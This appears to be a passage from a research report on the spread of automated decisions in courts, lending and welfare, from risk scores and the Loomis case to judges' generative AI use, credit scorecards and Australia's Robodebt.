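Risk scores reached sentencing later. Virginia built one into its state sentencing guidelines in 2002 to help judges pick out non-violent offenders who could safely avoid prison. Supporters said judges were already predicting who would reoffend and scores would help them do it better, according to *Punishing Risk* (2018). In 2017 the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws for states to copy, endorsed considering risk. *Judging Risk* reports that the federal First Step Act of 2018 uses risk scores to allocate prison programmes and decide some releases.

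The main legal test came in Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because he could not check the company's secret formula, the scores described groups instead of him as an individual, and they took his sex into account.

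In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning with every score, saying among other things that the formula was secret, that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

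The ruling removed a legal obstacle to adoption without requiring evidence that the tool worked. It also left each judge to decide where considering a score becomes relying on it.

### What kind of model is in use today

Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 counties use risk assessment to help decide bail and pretrial detention, and that at least 27 states use it in sentencing. The county figure comes from a map by two campaign groups, Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice. That is about a third of American counties, but the share of defendants could be very different because counties range from a few hundred residents to about ten million. Neither number shows how many places have dropped a tool.

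Most of these tools add up points or use a regression. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* describes the sentencing instruments as regression models, and Stevenson and Cox note that Burgess's scoring method is still used. Researchers were experimenting with regression for prediction by the 1940s, so the typical tool uses a type of model that is 70 to 100 years old. An exception is Philadelphia's probation department, which in 2009 began sorting people by risk with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

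The age of a scoring technique is a poor guide to how much accuracy courts lose by using it. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of past convictions, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, with 67% accuracy against 65%. Kleinberg and colleagues' model did much better than judges in New York, but that comparison doesn't show how much better it would do than a good points score. Simple scores are also easier to challenge in court, because a defendant can see which fact raised the number.

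### Partial reversal

Adoption has followed changes in policy more closely than improvements in prediction. Illinois adopted risk scores after a corruption scandal, parole boards after attacks on their discretion, and bail courts after a campaign against cash bail. Later policy changes could leave a score without a purpose, as in states that abolished parole.

Critics have also objected to the scores themselves. Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, accepted that reformers hoped to use the scores to reduce prison populations, but argued that the scores would worsen racial disparities because they depend mainly on criminal history, which is closely tied to race. Early tables used race openly. Clark Tibbitts, who revised Burgess's method for the Pontiac reformatory, counted being Black against a prisoner. Today's tools omit race, but many of their inputs correlate with it. In 2020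 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support, saying the tools could not be separated from racial inequality in the underlying data.

Although some supporters have withdrawn their backing, courts have not generally stopped using risk scores, and some new laws limit the scores without banning them. When Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, it let courts keep using risk scores but barred judges from denying release based on a score alone.

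## How far have judges taken up generative AI?

Judges can use generative AI without their court adopting it, so the best evidence of how many do is a December 2025 survey of US federal judges. Most respondents had tried an AI tool at work, but few used one every week and almost none reported drafting rulings with one.

### What federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, chosen at random to include about 29% of each type. The questionnaire asked how often they used each of 12 products, including ChatGPT and the research tools built into the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, for judicial work, and 112 judges replied.

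Of the 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one tool, with 22.4% using one weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The other 38.4% had never used any of them. Judges preferred the legal databases' tools to general chatbots. Only one judge had used Anthropic's Claude, and only rarely.

The judges also said what they used AI for, as LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) sets out:

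| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% |
| Editing documents filed in a case | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |

Legal research can shape a ruling even if the judge writes every word, because a judge can't follow a precedent they never see. But the survey counts judges rather than cases, so it doesn't measure how much judges use AI.

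Clerks and interns do much of the research and drafting in a judge's chambers. 39.8% of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. A third of judges permitted or encouraged staff to use AI, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered training to 45.5% of the judges.

### What a 22.3% response rate does to the figures

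The law firm Reed Smith puts the survey's margin of error at about nine percentage points in *Live from Judicial Orbit*, so the share of federal judges who have used AI at work is probably between 53% and 71%. The margin covers only random sampling error, not any differences between the 112 judges who replied and the 390 who didn't.

The share of all 502 judges who had used AI at work would be 14% if none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but if the judges who didn't reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, the share would be 38%, and the headline would be that most federal judges had never used it at work.

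The survey's figures could be too high or too low. They would be too high if judges interested in AI were more willing to answer, and too low if judges who rely on it preferred to say nothing. Some non-users did reply, including four who left the questionnaire blank and emailed to say that they did not use AI. Bankruptcy judges supplied 28% of the replies although they are 18% of the judges, and only six appeals judges answered.

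The figure for drafting rulings is the least reliable. It represents only two people, so with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. Judges also have the most reason to be discreet about this question.

There is even less evidence about state courts. A survey sent to 135 judges in San Diego County had a response rate of 10% to 12%, or about 15 replies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*.

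The federal survey is also a year old. By March 2026 federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

### Faulty rulings

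Two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings in the summer of 2025 and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them. The Mississippi judge's temporary order cited invented cases, misquoted state law and referred to parties and declarations that did not exist. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, according to Obermayer's *Mathieu Shapiro Analyzes the Ethical Risks of Judicial AI Hallucinations* (2026). An appeal in the case was pending in September 2026. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case.

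Neither judge had typed the prompts, so both could truthfully have said in a survey that they did not use AI themselves. The AI use in these rulings came to light only because the errors were so conspicuous. If a clerk uses AI and checks every citation, the ruling will contain no such evidence. The two cases are therefore a minimum count of AI-drafted rulings, and we can infer little from them about how common AI drafting is.

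AI errors can also reach a ruling when no one in chambers uses AI. A California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had submitted, according to Broadband Breakfast. Judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, so a chatbot's error in a lawyer's draft can become part of the court's order.

### The price of disclosure

Some judges have used AI openly. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means to help with an insurance dispute, and described doing so in a published opinion. Later that year he did the same for a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines.

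Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has also spoken publicly about his experiments. In a February 2026 footnote, the appeals court above him criticised judges' use of AI. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools", quoting Senator Chuck Grassley, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026). She conceded that it was uncertain whether Rodriguez had used AI in the case under appeal. He ran the evidence through AI after finishing his own opinion, to compare the results, according to *AI Advisory*, a blog by the AI security company JetStream.

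Judges who read that footnote have a reason to keep quiet about their own use of AI, so researchers have begun to look for signs of it in judicial texts.

### How detectors work and how they go wrong

An AI detector is a program that classifies a passage by how closely it resembles text written by people or by language models. Simple detectors use features that a reader could count. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal lawsuits, uses unusually even sentence length, words that language models overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. Commercial detectors learn their features from large collections of labelled text. The user sets a threshold, and any passage that scores above it counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing.

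The best AI-text detectors do well on general prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four and found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It was the only one that could reliably catch AI text while wrongly flagging 0.5% or less of human text.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when AI text is rare. Suppose clerks drafted 20 of 1,000 court opinions with AI, and a detector catches 19 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 980. About five of the roughly 24 opinions it flags would be human work. If the false-positive rate were 5%, 49 of the 68 flagged opinions would be human work.

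Detectors also do worse on kinds of text that differ from their training data. Legal prose has a narrower vocabulary than ordinary writing and repeats standard wording, which gives a detector less information, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 article on a study of state courts. When the Stanford researchers ran one detector on a set of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from Santa Clara County, California, it flagged between 10% and 98% of them, depending on its settings.

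### AI on the other side of the bench

Complaints are the firmest evidence of AI writing in courts, because researchers can compare thousands of them from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* applied a detector to a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged almost none from before 2023. The share flagged was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. If the sample was spread evenly, each year's figure is based on about 200 complaints, so the 18% figure could be off by about five points.

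*The New Pro Se* reached a similar conclusion by counting its three features. Flagged complaints rose by a net 9.8%, and by 13.9% among complaints not written on a court's standard form.

The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings that AI had almost certainly helped to write. These came from a database, kept by the Paris legal researcher Damien Charlotin, of cases in which judges have caught people citing fictitious authorities. The researchers then estimated the share of new complaints that resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco. Both counties' figures exclude debt-collection cases.

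Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, a serious problem because many people who sue without a lawyer are not native speakers. It adds that detectors miss paraphrased AI text. In one experiment, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

The first objection is a strong reason not to use a detector to accuse a particular person, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. Non-native speakers also sued without lawyers in 2019, and the detector flagged almost none of their complaints, so false positives can explain the rise only if the mix of people suing has changed a great deal. The second objection suggests that the true share is higher than 18%. The exact share is uncertain, but the steep rise is hard to explain without AI.

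In a Texas voting case, the Justice Department submitted results from Pangram, an AI detector, and described the other side's work as "defense by ChatGPT", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026). Some of the defence filings had already disclosed the use of AI, as a new rule in that court district required.

Complaints also add to judges' workload. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-standing level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Pro Se Automation*. The growth is concentrated in case types that involve formulaic documents, where AI would help most. These cases are not ending sooner, and the number of docket entries they generated in their first 180 days was 158% higher in 2025 than before AI.

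Judges must also check more citations. By April 2026 Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts had penalised people for AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court ordered one Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. The extra checking gives judges a reason to use AI themselves, but no one has shown that it has led them to do so.

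### Are judges publishing AI-written opinions?

In December 2026 the law professor Lawrence Lessig greeted "the rise of AI written judicial opinions" with the words "Welcome Judges!" in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026). Others have begun using AI-text detectors to look for such opinions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis of federal opinions from CourtListener, a free online archive.

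AI use is harder to measure in opinions than in complaints because opinions are long, and some analyses count a document as using AI if any passage in it is flagged. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found that almost half of recent economics preprints had at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classified as AI. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human passages, and its errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance of flagging at least one of the 20 300-word passages in a 6,000-word opinion written without AI.

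Even when a detector correctly finds AI text in an opinion, the judge may have asked a model to decide the case, a clerk may have asked one to tidy the prose, or the court may have copied from a litigant's AI-written brief. Only the first would mean that AI had replaced the judge's reasoning. Running the detector on opinions that the same judges wrote before 2023 would help estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing, but it would not show who did the reasoning in the newer opinions.

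The survey's 1.8% figure and the claims that use has risen can both be correct. The survey covered judges' own use a year earlier, while a detector examines text from everyone who contributed to the document.

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges' use of generative AI should rise. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even to interpret a single disputed term. GPT-5's perfect score on the car-accident case in Posner and Saran's experiment weakens that claim for simple legal questions. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) asks whether law written by AI can have the legitimacy of law made by people, a question that better models would not settle.

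### Rules that trail behind use

In July 2025 the administrators of the US federal courts issued interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. Efforts to write binding rules have stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the main project amid disputes over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI.

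North Carolina's supreme court has no AI rule, and only one of the state's trial districts has issued an order on AI, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. In New York, a state senator has introduced a bill to bar judges from using fabricated legal authority in their writings. The Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) presents it as a move against AI, but a ban on fabricated authority would still let judges draft with AI and check the result.

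Martin (2026) proposes in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the judiciary run its own secure system where judges could test the most advanced models. Judges now have to choose among commercial products, and those who use public chatbots risk exposing confidential material.

### England and Wales, Brazil and China

Courts in England and Wales have moved further towards official use. Senior judges issued guidance in December 2023 that accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against it for legal research, the most common use among American judges. The judiciary has since given judges access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge disclosed using AI to summarise documents for a ruling.

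As in the United States, the documented failures mostly involve people who submit material to the courts, rather than judges. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write.

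Brazil's courts have about 80 million pending cases, and their leaders have promoted AI to reduce the backlog. In December 2024 the Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts summaries and case reports for its judges. In March 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted rules that permit generative AI as an aid and require human review. About half of the judges who answered the council's 2024 survey had used generative AI, close to the American figure a year later. Like the American survey, the council's depended on who chose to reply.

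China's Supreme People's Court told courts in December 2022 to build AI into their work but not to let it replace judges. In 2024, Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced a system based on a large language model to help judges with tasks from reading case files to drafting judgments.

Court leaders in Brazil and China chose these systems, and the dates they were introduced are known, as with Illinois's parole score. In the United States, individual judges and clerks began using AI before their courts had decided whether they should.

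## Why did lenders automate so early?

American lenders began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers did so. This took only about 20 years partly because lenders could measure their mistakes in money. Parole scores began 30 years earlier but probably took more than 50 years to reach half of the states. Lenders have since been slow to replace their scorecards with newer kinds of model.

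### From one finance company to most large banks

The economist David Durand used statistics to separate good consumer loans from bad ones in 1941, but commercial credit scoring began with Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, who founded Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, in 1956. When they began selling a statistical scorecard in 1958, only American Investments adopted it, according to a history on the website of the lender OppLoans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the first users were large stores and finance companies.

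Fair Isaac designed each early scorecard around a single lender's customers, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, so one bank's scorecard was little use to another.

Credit cards gave banks a stronger reason to pay for a scorecard. Use of general-purpose cards more than doubled over the 1970s. Each account was small and earned little, so a bank could not afford to have a loan officer study every application. A scorecard is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to use on another million people. The Federal Reserve concluded that lending on this scale needed statistical methods, so scoring helped create the mass-market card business as well as replace clerks.

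By the late 1980s, computers had turned local credit bureaus into a national system. In 1987 lenders could buy the first widely available scores calculated only from bureau records, and the general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989. A lender could now score strangers without any data of its own. Fair Isaac later estimated that its scores were used in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year, though that is the vendor's own figure.

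Mortgages followed in the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended bureau scores. In 1995 both also released automated underwriting software that combined an applicant's credit record with facts such as the size of the loan relative to the house price, then either cleared the loan or referred it to a human underwriter. Lenders had a strong reason to use the software because they wanted to sell their loans to these two companies. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported that Freddie Mac's system predicted default more accurately than human underwriters and approved more borrowers.

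Small-business loans seemed too varied to score until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history was a good guide to whether the business would repay, especially on loans under $100,000. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) analysed 95 of the 99 banking organisations that replied to a survey of the 200 largest in America. Nine of the 95 had adopted small-business scoring before 1995, and 55 had by June 1997, a rise from 9% to 58% in about two and a half years.

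| Kind of lending | First use of scoring | Later extent |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit and finance companies | Late 1950s | Most large finance companies by the end of the 1970s |
| Bank loans and credit cards | 1960s–70s | Most of the largest banks and card issuers by the end of the 1970s |
| Mortgages | Mid-1990s | FICO scores in more than 75% of new mortgages by 2007, by Fair Isaac's estimate |
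| Small-business loans | 1990s | 58% of 95 large banking organisations by June 1997 |

Larger organisations adopted small-business scoring earlier, as did those based in the New York Federal Reserve district and those with many branches but few separately chartered banks. The last finding fits the idea that decentralised groups leave lending to local managers. The chief executive's education and years in the job made no significant difference. The 58% is a share of institutions, however, and small-business loans averaged only 1.7% of their portfolios.

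### How a scorecard works

A model builder starts with past borrowers whose outcomes are known. Defaults are rare, so the builder deliberately includes extra ones; a traditional rule of thumb calls for at least 1,500. A logistic regression then estimates how strongly each fact in the application or credit record predicts repayment, and the builder converts the results into points. Finally, the builder tests the model on borrowers held back from the sample. A typical model uses eight to fifteen facts. A made-up one with three shows the idea:

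| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | None 45, one 25, more 5 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 50% 35, 50–90% 20, over 90% 5 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 5 years 20, 1–5 years 12, under 1 year 0 |

An applicant who has missed one payment, uses 40% of her limit and opened her first account two years ago scores 25 + 35 + 12 = 72.

The regression models the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so adding points multiplies the odds. If every ten points double the odds, and 16 applicants scoring in the 70s repay for each one who defaults, then eight repay for each default in the 60s and 32 in the 80s.

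The lender also needs a cut-off. Suppose it earns $200 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $1,800 on a default. One default cancels the profit from nine good loans, so the lender should accept anyone with better than nine-to-one odds, or a default risk below 10%:

profit per loan = (1 − default risk) × $200 − default risk × $1,800

| Score | Applicants | Default risk | Expected profit per loan | Total |
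|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 200 | 1.5% | $170 | $34,000 |
| 80–89 | 300 | 3% | $140 | $42,000 |
| 70–79 | 250 | 6% | $80 | $20,000 |
| 60–69 | 150 | 11% | −$20 | −$3,000 |
| 50–59 | 100 | 20% | −$200 | −$20,000 |

With a cut-off of 70, the lender makes $96,000. Accepting everyone would yield $73,000, and a cut-off of 80 would yield $76,000 because it would turn away 235 people who would have repaid. The applicant with 72 points gets her loan. If a default cost $3,800 instead, the acceptable risk would fall to 5% and the lender would refuse her.

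In a scorecard, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In traditional underwriting, by contrast, a loan officer often applied a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and rejected an applicant who failed any of them.

### What made lending easy to automate

Consumer loans are numerous and much alike, so a lender can spread the cost of a model over many decisions and has plenty of past cases to learn from. Multimillion-dollar loans to large companies are fewer and less alike, and the Federal Reserve found in 2007 that human judgment was still the only practical way to assess them. The same banks made both kinds of loan, under the same managers and regulators, so the difference between the loans is a good explanation for why scoring spread to one and not the other.

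Lenders also find out quickly whether their predictions were right. Credit bureau scores typically predict serious late payment over the next 18 to 24 months, and in riskier markets many borrowers default within a year. A lender can therefore see when its model has become inaccurate and re-estimate it, usually every couple of years. Illinois's parole actuaries, by contrast, left some tables unchanged for well over a decade.

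Lenders bear the cost of both kinds of mistake. They lose money on a bad loan, and a good applicant they turn away takes her business elsewhere. They have the same missing-outcomes problem as judges, but they can pay to get some of the missing data. In the example above, the lender could accept 100 people from the 60–69 band as an experiment, at an expected cost of $2,000. It can also look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders. A judge cannot release defendants as the same kind of experiment, because other people would bear the consequences.

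Mortgages complicate this point, because banks often sell them and the buyer then bears any loss. That may be why the software came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which stood to lose money on the loans they bought.

American law also recognised credit scoring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, expanded in 1976, bars lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex and marital status. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may use age in a scoring system only if the system is empirically derived and "demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, the lender must build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, develop it for a legitimate business purpose, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Even then, the lender cannot count old age against an applicant.

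Loan officers relying on judgment were not allowed to score age in the same way. A lender with a scorecard could also show a regulator exactly which facts it had used, while an officer's reasons might be unrecorded. But stores and finance companies had already been scoring applicants for about 15 years when Congress passed the act. The rule may have encouraged the banks that started scoring in the 1970s, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the credit card boom.

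### What one lender gained

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold and financed used cars for people with low incomes or poor credit, using data from before and after it adopted credit scoring. Interest rates averaged close to 30%, about 35% of loans defaulted in the first year, and fewer than 40% of borrowers repaid in full.

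Before June 2001, the company did not look at applicants' credit bureau records. Dealership staff asked about income, work and family, often without formally recording the answers, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began calculating its own credit score from bureau data. It kept the minimum down payment the same or lowered it slightly for safer applicants, raised it to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest, and let people with better scores finance newer, more expensive cars.

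Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. The gain was similar for high-risk and low-risk applicants. Fewer high-risk applicants bought a car, and those who did defaulted less often. Low-risk customers defaulted about as often as before, but borrowed more at the same high interest rates.

Einav and colleagues compared calendar year 2000 with the year from July 2001, without a control group, and the economy slowed in between. They adjusted for local unemployment and house prices and saw gains at every dealership, so a downturn is unlikely to explain the improvement. These gains are in the lender's profit, though. Some refused customers may have avoided a loan they could not repay, and others may have gone without a car they needed to get to work.

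The effect on local managers is less settled. The 2009 draft found little sign that scoring narrowed the profit gaps between dealerships. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), found that it did, and its abstract interprets this as scoring making up for differences in how well managers knew their customers.

This company adopted scoring more than 40 years after Fair Isaac's first sale. Its executives traced the idea to a quantitatively minded senior manager who arrived in the late 1990s, and the company then spent several years developing and testing it. Lending as a whole automated early, but some lenders were decades behind.

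### Why newer methods spread slowly

Machine-learning models can pick up interactions between variables that a simple scorecard misses, but relatively few European banks report using AI to score borrowers. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten used it for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) puts those ten at about 67% of the large banks reporting that use, which implies a total of about 15. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) lists 110 large banks in the 2024 supervisory data, so roughly one in seven was scoring credit with AI.

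The same banks use AI widely for other work. Machado, an ECB supervisor, reports in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that more than 85% of the large banks use it in some form, and that banks are now deploying it mainly in IT operations, legal documents and customer support. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) gives a figure of 92% for EU banks generally.

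One obstacle to using more complex models is the duty to explain refusals. Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons, and "your score was too low" is not enough. With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by looking at where the applicant lost points. The applicant with 72 points lost 20 for a missed payment, eight for a short credit history and none for her use of credit, so the missed payment comes first. In a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else in the file. The lender needs a second tool to estimate how much each fact contributed, and must then check that the estimate is right.

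Supervisors also expect banks to control their models. American guidance from 2011 calls for independent validation, documentation and continued monitoring. Machado argued that a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms useful for decisions. The workshop banks mostly chose decision-tree models, ran them alongside their existing tools at least for a time, and did not let any model keep learning after deployment.

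The benefits may be too small to justify that work at every bank. In a 2022 study of American mortgages, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that a machine-learning model predicted default only modestly better than logistic regression. Replacing an officer's impressions with any score could bring a much larger improvement. A lender with millions of customers can still profit from a slight improvement, but a small lender may not recover the cost of validation. The workshop banks reported greater accuracy and lower default rates, but Singh and colleagues noted that banks still struggled to put a financial value on the benefits.

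None of the workshop banks used generative AI to score credit. They cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness, and preferred models tailored to lending. This suggests that regulation is only part of the explanation, since a bank would have little reason to choose a costly general-purpose model when a cheap specialised one already does the job well.

Britain's figures cover a range of financial firms, including insurers and investment firms. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, although the mix of firms changed. Generative AI made up 56% of their AI systems. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected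 to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.

These figures leave out old scorecards that reject applications automatically, because those are not AI agents, so they do not show that people make most lending decisions. The 2024 edition of the survey asked a broader question, and techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. European banks told the ECB that people decide most loans, but that decisions on small retail loans are sometimes automated.

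### The SCHUFA ruling

European law limits how far lenders can automate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

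It was unclear whether the article covered a credit bureau that calculates a score but does not lend. A German applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants might not get an explanation, because the lender would have a duty to explain but lack the information, while the credit bureau would have the information but no duty to share it. In February 2025 the court added, in an Austrian case, that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the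 result, and that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy that duty.

The ruling gave lenders a reason to show that the score was only one factor in their decisions. SCHUFA said that most of its clients had described the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. That may be true, but a lender that admitted otherwise would have put itself and SCHUFA under Article 22. The German government proposed a new law on scoring, but it lapsed when parliament was dissolved. SCHUFA announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that consumers can check, a design much closer to Fair Isaac's points than to a modern machine-learning model.

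There is little evidence of changes inside the lenders. At its workshops between May and August 2025, about a year and a half after the judgment, the ECB found that some banks still automated small retail loans, which the exceptions can allow. Banks also disagreed about what keeping a human involved requires. For some, it meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked.

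## Why did some welfare agencies automate quickly, and what happened next?

A welfare agency handles every claim in its territory, so a single decision can put all of them through a new system, while banks and most courts chose their scores one institution at a time. Between 2013 and 2016, agencies in Michigan, the Netherlands, Australia and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced automated systems and reached full scale within two years. Three of them later had to compensate people they had wrongly pursued for money.

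| System | Start | Time to full scale | People affected | Main error found | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | About 18 months | About 433,000 | Treated yearly income as if people earned it evenly | Over 4 years to end the method, 5 to cancel the debts |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | Immediate | About 40,000 wrongly accused | Treated conflicting records as fraud | 22 months to stop, almost 9 years to a settlement |
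| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 (risk model) | Immediate | More than 40,000 parents | Full repayment for small mistakes; nationality as a risk factor | About 7 years to an official reckoning |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | August 2016 | Immediate | About 15,000 calls a year | Some miscalculated scores; racial disparities | County replaced the model in 2018 and kept the tool |

### Robodebt's arithmetic

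Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures for the whole year. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had long compared the two sets of records. When the records differed, staff could ask the recipient or the employer for payslips.

The scheme popularly known as Robodebt began in July 2015 and removed most of that work. The government sent recipients a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26 and charged them for any benefit above what that average allowed. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old.

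Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above $100 that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of $26,000. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year and truthfully reports no income.

| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
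| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

Suppose a man earns the same $26,000 in 13 fortnights but claims the benefit during those fortnights and hides his pay. He is entitled to nothing and owes $7,150. The averaged calculation gives $5,850 for him too, so it can't distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one. It is right only for someone whose pay was about the same all year.

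The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that the assumption of steady income fits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

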